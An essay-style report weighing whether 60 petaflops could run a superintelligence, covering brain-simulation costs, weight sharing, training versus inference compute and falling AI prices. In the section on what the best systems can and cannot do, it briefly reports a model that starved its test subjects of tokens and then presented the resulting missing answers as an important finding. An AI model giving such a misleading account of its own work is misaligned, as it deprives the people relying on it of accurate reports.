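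### What it costs to copy a brain

The most expensive approach is to skip nothing. The estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom made in 2008 for emulating a human brain rise steeply with the level of detail. AI Impacts lists them with the year in which each was expected to come within reach of a supercomputer:

| What the program copies | FLOP/s | One second of thought on 60 petaflops | Projected year |
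|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons and their connections | 1e18 | 17 seconds | 2019 |
| Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 1e22 | 46 hours | 2033 |
| The cell's chemistry | 1e25 | 5.3 years | 2044 |

Supercomputers passed 1e18 FLOP/s on the TOP500 list in 2022, three years later than projected. Neuroscientists have since run simulations at roughly the first two levels of detail, though not of a complete and accurate human brain.

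The largest detailed simulation is of a mouse cortex, which researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle ran on the Fugaku supercomputer, as GeekWire (2025) reports. It has nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments. Using the whole machine, which has a ranked speed of 442 petaflop/s, the researchers needed up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute says simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

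If Fugaku ran at its ranked speed throughout, it used about 1.4e12 FLOP per neuron for each simulated second. At that rate, simulating a human brain's 86 billion neurons in real time would take about 1.2e23 FLOP/s, and a 60-petaflop machine would need 23 days to simulate one second. Fugaku probably did less arithmetic than this, because such simulations rarely reach a computer's ranked speed.

Fugaku has already reached human scale with simpler neurons. RIKEN's *Fugaku Showcase* (2026) describes a 2022 simulation of 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses, covering the cortex, the cerebellum and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. It reproduced some of the electrical rhythms of a brain at rest. RIKEN's researchers expect whole-brain simulations of mice to be feasible by 2030 and of non-human primates by 2040. They expect human whole-brain simulations to need roughly another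 tenfold increase in computing power.

Neither simulation thinks or behaves like an animal. The simulated mouse cortex has no plasticity, so it can't learn, and it receives only crude sensory input. Arkhipov says that a monkey's brain of 6 billion neurons could fit on Fugaku, but stresses that this wouldn't make the model complete or accurate. These projects measure how much computing power a given level of biological detail requires, but they can't show whether intelligence needs that detail.

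### Copying the parts or doing the job

The main reply to the sceptics is that simulating a device part by part takes far more computing power than doing the device's job. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes compares two ways of multiplying numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate a pocket calculator's chip, tracking how thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors affect one another, and read off the answer. The second way is slower by orders of magnitude, and someone who knew only that way would badly overestimate how much computing power multiplication needs.

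His other example is the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011, a programmer struggled to get full speed from a perfectly accurate emulator (a program that imitates the console) on a 3-gigahertz PC, whose clock was 1,000 times as fast. Yet in the 1990s, people had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs. Their emulators needed patches for some games and didn't always match the original picture, but the games were recognisably the same. The last bit of accuracy therefore required a clock about 120 times as fast. Another program simulated every transistor of even older games, and with that method the fastest PC of 2011 could not run *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed.

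These examples show that a large saving in computation is possible, but not how large it would be for a brain. We know that a calculator's job is to multiply, and the emulator's developers could check whether a game still played properly, but neuroscientists don't yet know which of a neuron's activities are its job. Dettmers notes that aircraft fly without copying birds, and he agrees that AI need not copy every detail of the brain. For him, the question is which details it can leave out. He also calls it "rather arrogant" to promise better algorithms than the brain's before anyone understands how it learns.

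Byrnes answers that people can learn rocket engineering, although nothing like it existed when the brain evolved. He infers that the brain's learning method must rely on very general assumptions, such as that patterns tend to recur, and he can't see how a method that general could also be impossibly intricate. Like the small genome, this is a reason to expect a short program, but a short program may still take a lot of computation to run.

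### The comparison with quantum computers

Heninger's strongest argument that chips would need enormous resources to do what neurons do is an analogy with quantum computers. Shor's algorithm lets a quantum computer find the prime factors of a large number efficiently. An ordinary computer can simulate this, but the obvious method requires storing 2^n numbers for n quantum bits. At 8 bytes per number, simulating 46 quantum bits would nearly fill the 690 TB of memory in a 60-petaflop share of Fugaku, and each further quantum bit would double the requirement. If the brain relied on anything similar, no plausible supercomputer could match it. Heninger thinks the brain's dynamics probably depend ultimately on quantum physics, but he says he is not an expert on quantum computing and isn't very confident in the analogy.

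Byrnes replied that the idea is coherent but he sees no reason to believe it. Different kinds of hardware, such as ordinary processors and graphics chips, do have different strengths. But for Heninger to be right, intelligence would have to depend on some subproblem that neurons solve very fast and chips very slowly. Byrnes asked what that subproblem might be, and Heninger didn't name one. Even Dettmers, who is more pessimistic about AGI than Heninger, doesn't think the brain uses quantum computing in a way that would help it much.

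Byrnes also pointed out that long before anyone built a quantum computer, mathematicians knew how to factor large numbers on ordinary machines and knew it would take too long. By contrast, nobody has a program that would clearly be superintelligent if only it ran faster, so slow chips can't be the only obstacle. Heninger agreed that researchers lack the program but thinks they also lack suitable hardware.

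The sceptics' case would be much stronger if a simulated worm or fly behaved like the real animal only when the program included computationally demanding detail from inside its neurons, or if someone identified the subproblem that Byrnes asked for. Their case would be much weaker if a simulation built from simple neurons learned and behaved as the animal does. Dettmers suggested a test of this kind in 2015, when he wrote that a simulated visual system would be useful evidence about AI if it could recognise images well.

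### What AI on ordinary chips has already settled

Today's AI systems are evidence too, even though they don't simulate brains. Their units are far simpler than neurons, and they run on ordinary chips. Some have now proved famous mathematical conjectures, so that work doesn't require whatever is special about the dynamics of neurons. These systems also suggest that 1e21 FLOP/s is much too high as a general estimate of the computing power intelligent thought needs. Reaching that speed would take more than half a million H100s at peak speed, far more than developers use to run one copy of a language model.

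The sceptics can still argue that some other human abilities depend on things neurons do easily but chips need a lot of computation to reproduce. These abilities might include learning a new job from a few weeks' experience or controlling a body in an unfamiliar place. If a superintelligence needed such an ability and chips had no more efficient way to provide it, 60 petaflops could be too little, however good the machine was at mathematics.

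Dettmers allows that a machine could surpass people without having all their abilities. By AGI he means a system that responds as a competent person would, without silly mistakes, and his recent definition also includes physical work. In earlier comments he said computers might achieve a different kind of intelligence, "Maybe superior in many aspects, but not AGI in the general sense". He added that he would largely agree with a colleague's more optimistic forecast if people counted as AGI a system that makes stupid mistakes but solves problems better than humans on average.

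## Whether a machine can do without the brain's rewiring

A brain has to change physically to learn a new job. Avoiding this rewiring does little to reduce the arithmetic needed to run a mind, though people who think 60 petaflops is plenty often count it as an advantage of computers. They may mean that a computer learns by overwriting numbers in memory instead of altering tissue, or that a finished AI can keep its weights fixed and skip learning altogether. Both are true of today's AI systems.

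### Overwriting numbers instead of altering tissue

Living tissue changes slowly. Some lasting changes to a synapse require the cell to build new receptors, and neuroscientists describe gene activation in neurons as rapid when it happens within minutes. Erik De Schutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, says networks of neurons can rewire themselves over tens of minutes. By contrast, a 60-petaflop share of Fugaku could overwrite 1e14 one-byte weights in about a hundredth of a second, if it writes to memory as fast as it reads.

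That could make learning faster, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations that thinking takes. New synapses grow too rarely to add much to Carlsmith's estimate, so a computer that doesn't have to wait for tissue to grow avoids only a small part of B.

A more useful difference is that a program can use one stored number in many places, which engineers call weight sharing. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives the example of an edge detector, which a convolutional network learns once but the visual cortex has to learn separately for each part of the field of view.

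Suppose a picture has 100 × 100 positions and an edge detector looks at nine pixels, so it needs nine weights. Suppose also that one position in ten contains an edge, and that a detector needs 1,000 examples of edges to learn to detect them.

| | Separate detector at each position | One shared detector |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to store | 90,000 | 9 |
| Pictures needed for training | 10,000 | 1 |
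| Multiplications per picture | 90,000 | 90,000 |

All 1,000 edges in a picture help to train the shared detector, while a separate detector at one position gets an edge in only one picture out of ten. The saving in training pictures is less than 10,000-fold, because edges in the same picture tend to look alike. Weight sharing also saves memory, but it doesn't reduce the number of multiplications at run time, because the program still has to apply nine weights at each of 10,000 positions.

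Reusing weights also reduces the traffic between memory and processor, because the processor can fetch nine weights once and use them 10,000 times. The brain can't do this, because it can use a synapse's strength only at that synapse.

Experiments with artificial networks show the effect of removing weight sharing. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) reports that image-recognition networks without weight sharing did considerably worse than convolutional ones and took far longer to train. Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, nearly closed the gap on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Their networks paused occasionally for a sleep-like phase that made neurons covering different parts of the image respond alike to the same input. Ott, Linstead and colleagues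 (2019), in *Learning in the Machine*, matched standard networks by training on shifted copies of the images, which, like video, show the same thing in many positions.

A brain that sees enough of the world could therefore learn nearly the same detector at every location. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) notes that neurons all over the brain's visual map respond to features such as the angle of a line, without explicit sharing. The brain seems to have needed extra synapses and experience because it lacks sharing, but to have lost comparatively little ability.

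Byrnes adds that the visual cortex is only 18% of the cortex, and he has no similarly neat account for most of the rest. Weight sharing may save less memory for language, because a brain hears words one after another and so can use the same synapses for each, much as a language model applies the same weights to every word of a text. Weight sharing somewhat supports Byrnes's view, against Cannell's, that an AI needs much less memory than one byte per synapse, but it gives almost no reason to think that an AI needs fewer operations than the brain.

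### Copying a trained system

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists another benefit of keeping a mind in computer memory. Such minds could copy themselves and trade experiences. A person who has spent 20 years becoming an engineer can't transfer those skills directly to anyone else, but a computer can copy 100 terabytes of weights in about 17 minutes at 100 gigabytes a second. If B is 1e15 FLOP/s and the machine runs 60 minds, developers have to train only one of them, whereas 60 human engineers would need a combined 1,200 years of upbringing and education.

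Developers already use a simple form of trading experiences when they train a neural network. Many copies of the network process different examples, and the program averages the resulting adjustments and applies them to every copy. Brains can't do this because no two have matching synapses.

Because a machine mind can be copied, the learning has to be done only once, however many copies people want to run. Each copy still needs as much computing power to run as the original.

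### How much computation fixed weights save

Skipping learning reduces the arithmetic only modestly. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it multiplies each weight it uses by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes about 2 FLOP per weight.

Training starts with the same calculation. The program then works backwards through the network to find out how to improve it. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights, so that it can adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can correct the layer before. Each calculation takes about another 2 FLOP per weight, so the totals are:

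- Running: 2 FLOP per weight per token
- Training: 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 FLOP per weight per token

An AI that never learns therefore needs about a third as much arithmetic per token as one that learns from everything it reads. If training only doubles the arithmetic needed to run a network, as Carlsmith assumes, the AI that never learns needs half as much.

Estimates for the brain are similar. Leaving out Carlsmith's allowance for learning would roughly halve his high total for synapses. The saving could be larger if a synapse stores more than one strength. In 2016, the neuroscientists Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed that each synapse contains several quantities that change at different speeds, which would help new memories form without erasing old ones. Carlsmith estimates, with great uncertainty, that such a network would take 2 to 30 times as many FLOP as one with a single number per synapse.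 But when Kaplanis and colleagues added 30 such variables to every connection of an artificial network in 2018, the network took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

Fixed weights contribute a factor of about three to k, the formula's term for the advantage of the best algorithm over the brain's method. That would matter if B were 1e17 FLOP/s, because the machine could then run 1.8 minds instead of 0.6. It would matter much less at 1e15, where the machine could run 180 instead of 60. Yudkowsky's human-level mind on a 286 needs a k of more than 50 million, so nearly all of that advantage would have to come from other sources. Anyone who starts from Byrnes's 1e14 can't apply the factor of three, because his estimate has no separate allowance for learning.

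Keeping the weights fixed reduces the memory needed more than it reduces the arithmetic. Training with Adam, a common method, typically takes about 16 bytes per weight, because it stores the weight, a high-precision copy of it, its current adjustment and two running averages. For 1e14 weights that comes to 1,600 terabytes, more than twice the 690 terabytes in the share of Fugaku. The finished network would fit in 100 terabytes, so the same machine could run a mind that it didn't have the memory to train this way.

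### Whether a system that never learns could be superintelligent

The saving doesn't help if a superintelligence has to learn. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a simple model of a brain in which transistors record which neurons are firing and fixed circuits determine which fire next. They use it to illustrate how much faster digital minds could think than people do. They concede that this device probably couldn't do a brain's work, and that it couldn't learn because its rules are built into the circuits.

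A supercomputer doesn't have that defect, since a program can change its weights at any time. But an AI whose operators never change its weights has a milder version of it. Carlsmith says that to match the brain, a computer must be able to learn new tasks, sometimes over long periods. In 2023 Byrnes thought that people's most important advantage over AI was their ability to work out how to do things they didn't already know how to do.

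How serious the limitation is depends partly on how long the work takes. Carlsmith points out that many tasks end before the slower kinds of plasticity could have any effect. Fixed weights are no handicap for those tasks. The AI systems that have proved famous conjectures normally keep their weights fixed while they work and record their progress as text. Running a laboratory for ten years is harder, because failures in the first year should change how the scientist thinks in the fifth.

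People who accept the objection can still reply that an AI has other ways to learn. It can keep new information in its context window, the text a model can take into account at once, or write notes and search them later. Its operators can also retrain it from time to time.

A context window fills up quickly. Someone who takes in four words a second for ten hours a day takes in about 53 million words a year, or roughly 70 million tokens. A window of a million tokens would hold about five days of that. The AI can keep condensed notes on the rest, but they help only if it writes down the right things and looks them up when they are needed.

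For isolated facts, putting information in a model's prompt works much better than training the model on it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) invented facts, such as that a certain metal melts when it gets cold. They trained a small language model, with 4 billion weights, on twenty of these facts one at a time, then asked it about the first nineteen. When each round of training only repeated the fact, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly. When each round used 24 varied examples, such as rewordings and questions with answers, it answered 46% correctly. The original model scored 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt, but the marking for that test was more lenient and also accepted answers that stated the fact without applying it.

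The forgetting depended mostly on how the researchers taught the later facts. In a separate test with ten later facts, the model still answered 44% to 48% of questions about the original fact if the later training used varied examples, and 8% to 9% if it used repetition. How they had taught the original fact made no clear difference. Some of the forgotten knowledge was also still in the weights. Training had raised the probability the model gave to a sentence stating each fact, and when the model trained by repetition could no longer answer any question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of that increase.

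Skills are harder to supply through a prompt. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods of teaching a model with 8 billion weights to use software tools, then answer financial questions, then answer biology questions. One method, which repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions, raised its financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the move to biology. Only one method left the model at or above its original scores in all three subjects. It changed the weights while keeping the model close to its own earlier behaviour. But methods of that kind were poor at replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to earn rewards for right answers, was best at that, though it was unreliable when the rewards were noisy.

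Continual learning already works in narrower settings. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, in which 25 product configurations arrived over time. Continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives and did not require keeping all the old data. But predicting when a machine needs maintenance is very different from a scientist's work, and the two language-model studies used small models that may learn less well than the best ones.

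The remaining difficulty has more to do with method than with computing power. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, training a network of 1e14 weights on a year's 70 million tokens takes 4.2e22 FLOP, or about eight days on 60 petaflops. If the program needed 24 versions of everything, as in the more successful of O'Neill's experiments, training would take a little over six months, or two days for a network of 1e12 weights. A 60-petaflop machine could therefore keep retraining an AI on its own experience, at least if the network is much smaller than 1e14 weights. But nobody has shown that an AI can build up skills in this way for years without losing others.

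### Training on 60 petaflops

Training an AI from scratch is a much larger job, and how large depends on whether the AI learns as a person does or as current models do. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 how much computation a person's upbringing takes. She multiplied 1e15 FLOP/s, roughly Carlsmith's central figure, by 30 years, or about 1e9 seconds, to get 1e24 FLOP. At full use, a 60-petaflop machine would need

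1e24 / 6e16 ≈ 1.7e7 seconds, or about 193 days.

In effect, the machine would put one mind through 30 years of experience at sixty times human speed.

Memory could prevent it from reaching that speed. If the program had to read each of 1e14 synapses a hundred times for every second of the mind's experience, the share of Fugaku could run the mind only about 1.3 times as fast as a person, and the upbringing would take 23 years. Several copies could shorten this by learning from different experiences at once and sharing each weight the processors fetch.

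Communication between chips may be less of a problem. Byrnes, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, imagines 400 chips that each simulate a small cube of brain tissue. Most of the brain's connections are short, so he estimates that only about 1e10 to 1.6e11 signals a second would cross between chips, roughly a thousandth of the total. Sixty times as many would still be below the 2.8e13 links a second implied by Fugaku's Graph500 score, although he warns that his figures are very rough.

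Cotra herself gave this approach a weight of only 5% in her forecasts, and she assumed that a machine would typically need about 1,000 times as much computation as a person. One reason was that many AI models already needed far more data than anyone encounters in a lifetime. Another was that 1e24 FLOP would have cost only about $10 million in 2019, so if that were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already.

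Byrnes replies that both reasons assume current learning methods. An AI that learned as the brain does should need about as much data as a brain, and companies can't use such an algorithm yet because nobody has discovered it. He also thinks Cotra counts the inefficiency of machines twice, because Carlsmith's figure is already expressed in computer FLOP. He expects the true multiplier to be well below one, since a program could carry out the brain's learning method without simulating neurons.

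Experience since 2020 supports Cotra's view of the methods companies use. Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known, at about 5e26 FLOP. That is 500 times Cotra's figure for a human lifetime, and a 60-petaflop machine would need about 264 years to repeat it. The compute estimate is very uncertain because, as Epoch AI notes, xAI's public statements are often vague.

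| What the training consists of | FLOP | Time on 60 petaflops |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years of a brain at 1e14 FLOP/s | 1e23 | 19 days |
| 30 years of a brain at 1e15 FLOP/s | 1e24 | 193 days |
| 30 years of a brain at 1e17 FLOP/s | 1e26 | 53 years |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 264 years |
| Cotra's lifetime figure with her factor of 1,000 | 1e27 | 530 years |

Developers have probably done larger training runs since. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would take more than 1,300 years on 60 petaflops. In May 2026 SpaceX said in a filing, quoted in Willison (2026), that Grok 5 was training at its Colossus II data centre. The quoted passage does not include the amount of computation.

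Colossus II is the largest known AI data centre, with the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At peak 8-bit speed it is about 50,000 times as fast as a 60-petaflop machine and could do the 5e26 FLOP of Grok 4's training in two days. Real training runs are slower because they use only part of the peak speed and often need numbers with more than 8 bits.

### Why a person needs so little training

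Byrnes calculates that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work, because the brain uses about the same amount of computation every year. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has suggested that the ratio for AI might be "several hundred million". Byrnes thinks Karnofsky extrapolated this figure from language models.

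The rule of 2 and 6 FLOP shows where most of the difference comes from. If a model trains on D tokens and handles T tokens in a year of work, the number of weights cancels out:

training / running = (6 × D) / (2 × T) = 3 × D / T.

Large language models of 2024 trained on around 15 trillion tokens. If a year of work is 70 million tokens, the ratio is about 640,000. Little of this comes from the factor of three for learning. Most comes from the amount of data, which would take someone more than 200,000 years to read at the pace assumed above. The ratio could be even higher for future systems, since Cotra expects that very capable AI may have to train on tasks in which each attempt is long, so the program does a lot of work for each lesson it learns.

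One explanation is that people die before they can train their brains fully. Byrnes attributes it to Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that, for a given amount of training computation, language models did best with about 20 training tokens per weight. If the brain's 1e14 synapses followed the same rule, they would need 2e15 tokens, or 29 million years of reading. Childhood couldn't evolve to be that long, so a large network with a short education may have worked better.

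If this explanation is right, developers could cut the computation needed at run time by far more than a factor of three. A small network that trains for a very long time can often match a larger one that trains briefly, and it takes fewer operations to run. An AI trained for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes might then need a much smaller network than the brain's. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) also calls the brain "severely undertrained" and gives this as one reason to expect enormous improvements in software.

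Byrnes thinks Shulman's explanation is partly right but doubts that it is the main one. His weakest objection is that he doesn't believe the brain's memory is as large as the argument requires. Even a network of 1e11 one-byte weights, which would fit his limit of 100 gigabytes, would need 29,000 years of reading by the same rule. He also points out that people often stop improving at a skill long before they run out of years to practise, which one wouldn't expect of a badly undertrained network. And he thinks the cortex learns so differently from a language model that the 20-token rule probably doesn't apply to it. Twenty years at 70 million tokens a year is only 1.4 billion tokens, and language models trained on so little text fall far short of an educated adult. The brain evidently learns more from each example, whether because of a better learning method, its great size or its other senses.

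Evolution may also have done part of the training. On this view, which Byrnes mostly rejects, the brain contains so much finely tuned machinery that it resembles an algorithm trained on millions of lifetimes. A million lifetimes at 1e24 FLOP each would take 1e30 FLOP, nearly all of which the ratio of 20 would leave out. But the human genome, at less than a gigabyte, can hold a good learning method but not the strengths of 1e14 synapses, which each person still has to learn.

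The explanations have very different implications for the owner of a 60-petaflop computer. If the machine can run 60 minds and the ratio is 20, it can train a new mind in four months. If the ratio is 300 million, training would take five million years, and the owner would have to get the weights from someone else.

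## How far algorithms have improved and how far they could

Language models are the most capable AI systems anyone has built, so the computation they need is the best guide to what engineered algorithms can do. Sixty petaflops is enough arithmetic to run thousands of copies of a large model, each writing about as fast as a person reads.

### What 60 petaflops can run today

A language model needs about 2 FLOP for each weight it uses on a token. Many of the largest models with downloadable weights use only a small part of the network for any one token, a design known as mixture of experts. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, stores about a trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them per token. Suppose a larger model uses 100 billion (1e11), and the machine keeps its arithmetic units busy 30% of the time. Then:

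- Computation per token: 2 × 1e11 = 2e11 FLOP
- Output: 0.3 × 6e16 / 2e11 = 90,000 tokens per second

That is enough for 9,000 separate streams of text at 10 tokens, or about seven words, a second each. With a model the size of Kimi K2, the machine could run about three times as many. With a model that used 1e14 weights on every token, the size at which Cannell expected rough human parity, it could run nine. Running more streams doesn't make any one stream faster, because the model has to finish each token in a stream before it starts the next. At 10 tokens a second, a stream takes 28 hours to produce a million tokens.

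The calculation assumes 60 petaflops at whatever precision the model uses, usually 8 or 16 bits. Thirty H100s reach that speed only with 8-bit numbers, and they run at half that speed with 16-bit numbers. The calculation also leaves out the work of comparing each new token with the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

Memory can cut the output much further. Thirty H100s hold 2.4 terabytes, and a trillion one-byte weights take up 1 terabyte. The rest stores a record of each stream's text so far, which the model processes for every new token. If the record takes 100 kilobytes per token and each stream works with 100,000 tokens, a stream needs 10 gigabytes, and the chips have room for 140 streams. At Cannell's figure of 1e12 bytes a second per chip, they can read their whole memory about 12 times a second, so the 140 streams together produce about 1,700 tokens a second, a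 fiftieth of what the chips' arithmetic speed would allow. The 60-petaflop share of Fugaku would have room for all 9,000 streams, whose records would fill only 90 of its 690 terabytes.

Chip buyers have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new index that rates hardware for running AI by its memory and chip-to-chip links as well as its FLOP/s. By that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

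Prices give a rough idea of how much computation the best models need. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, thirty of them, which supply about 60 petaflops, cost $60 an hour, enough to buy 1.5 million tokens. Assuming Anthropic pays about that much for computing and doesn't sell below the cost of its chips, 60 petaflops of its hardware must produce at least 420 tokens a second, or about forty streams of ten tokens a second each. The true number could be lower if Anthropic's chips are much cheaper per operation than rented H100s, and is probably higher if the company makes a healthy profit. One of the best AI systems therefore appears to fit comfortably within 60 petaflops of arithmetic, though it may need more memory than thirty H100s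 have.

### What the best systems can and cannot do

In some fields these systems now do what no person had done. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computers by its third day on the problem. An OpenAI system proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists appointed by OpenAI have affirmed the computer-checked version, according to *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026). The written version is 1,147 pages long.

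A three-day run could use a little computation or a lot, because a system can run many copies of a model at once. In three days, a 60-petaflop machine running the model with 1e11 active weights would write about 23 billion tokens, more than a person could read in 300 years. If Physical Superintelligence's system needed no more tokens than that, and its model is no larger, the supercomputer could also have found the proof in three days.

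The same generation of models does much worse at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six of them on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task, not even the two models that lead its index of benchmark results.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes failures from an earlier round of the tests. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style, with many examples to follow, Fable 5.1 produced one too crowded to read. Both models scored 65%, but Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job,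 since they may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. A person would still have to find and fix every mistake. One task, making a basic chart, had already been dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on its first attempt.

The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at work that requires judgement. That fits their success in mathematics, where a computer can check proofs, so a system can make many attempts and keep one that works. There is no comparable way to check whether a model has misread its own experiment. Mowshowitz notes that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

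These systems fall well short of superintelligence. They show that a program can be superhuman at some of the hardest intellectual work and still do a junior researcher's job poorly. Proofs of famous conjectures are therefore weak evidence that anyone is close to a general superintelligence, on a 60-petaflop machine or any other.

The failures are also only weak evidence that 60 petaflops is too little. Misreading an experiment looks more like a fault in what the model learned than a lack of computing power. A larger network might have avoided the mistake, but so might a better-trained one of the same size, or the different kind of algorithm that Byrnes thinks AI still needs.

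### How fast the cost is falling

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), dates the measured trend from 2023, and coarser evidence suggests a similar pace since 2021.

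These are prices, and prices can fall for reasons other than better algorithms. Chips get cheaper. Companies charge a premium for a new ability until rivals catch up, and some sell at a loss to win customers. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, and they suggest that a fading premium may be part of the reason. They also report that AI has become cheaper six times as fast as computing. On a logarithmic scale, the natural way to compare such rates, this means that computing gets about 1.5 times cheaper a year. Dividing that out of the 13-fold fall leaves about 8.5-fold for software, competition and everything else.

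*How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* explains that competition can lower prices only until profits are thin, while technical progress might continue for much longer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, it considered only models with downloadable weights, which nobody can charge much extra for because any company can host them, and then adjusted for cheaper chips. The remaining price drop was about threefold a year. This figure comes closest to what the 60-petaflop claim requires, because it covers the cost of running a system and excludes hardware improvements.

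Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analyzed 21,024 prices for 3,208 models and found that the price of a token, adjusted for model quality, fell only about twofold a year. Part of the difference from Roodman and Bye's 13-fold figure is that they follow the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu follows prices across the market. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because models that reason at length before answering use more tokens, and their token use grew faster than the price per token fell. On a fixed machine, needing ten times as many tokens to finish a job would cancel a tenfold reduction in the computation per token.

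Even the quality adjustment is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the estimated yearly fall changed by a factor of about 1.6. A cheap model that has seen the questions can score as well as an expensive model that is more capable.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

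The other main way to measure algorithms is by how much less computation a new one needs to train a model of the same quality. A widely cited 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues is that training a language model to a given level took 22,000 times less computation in 2023 than in 2012, an average improvement of about 2.5-fold a year.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the factor of 22,000 came from. They took a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so the modern network was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced,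 rather than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

Next they trained both types at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of training, from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one, and they estimated it at about 77-fold for the training budgets of 2017. Extrapolating to 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. This is the product of three factors: 352 from the move to transformers, 3.7 from a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of training data, and only about 2.6 from everything else. At small scale, they estimate that all the progress of those eleven years comes to less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

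Their networks had at most 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the models of 2023, so the larger figures depend on a long extrapolation. But the experiments give good reason to doubt that algorithms improve at a steady rate regardless of hardware. A single invention from 2017 could look like new progress every year, because its benefit grew as training budgets did. Many estimates assume instead that a software improvement is worth the same at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, makes this assumption and leaves testing it to future work.

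| What falls | Source | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price of a given score | Roodman and Bye | 13-fold |
| Price of a token, adjusted for quality | Zhu | about 2-fold |
| Price of a completed task | Zhu | none recently |
| Cost of running a model, software only | *The Price of Progress* | about 3-fold |
| Computation to train a model, 2012–2023 | Ho and colleagues | about 2.5-fold |
| The same, at small scale | Gundlach and colleagues | at most 1.5-fold |

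*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop raising an AI's abilities once there is too little training computation to exploit them. But it adds that developers may have found algorithms that suit large budgets because they had large budgets. If so, researchers whose budgets stopped growing would look for different improvements and might find plenty.

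The 60-petaflop claim could still be true even if some gains appear only in very large training runs, because other machines can do the training and a modest computer may be able to run the resulting program. The better balance of weights and data is an example. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, outperformed the company's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion, after about the same amount of training computation. Chinchilla needed a quarter of the arithmetic to produce each token.

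### Forethought's twelve orders of magnitude

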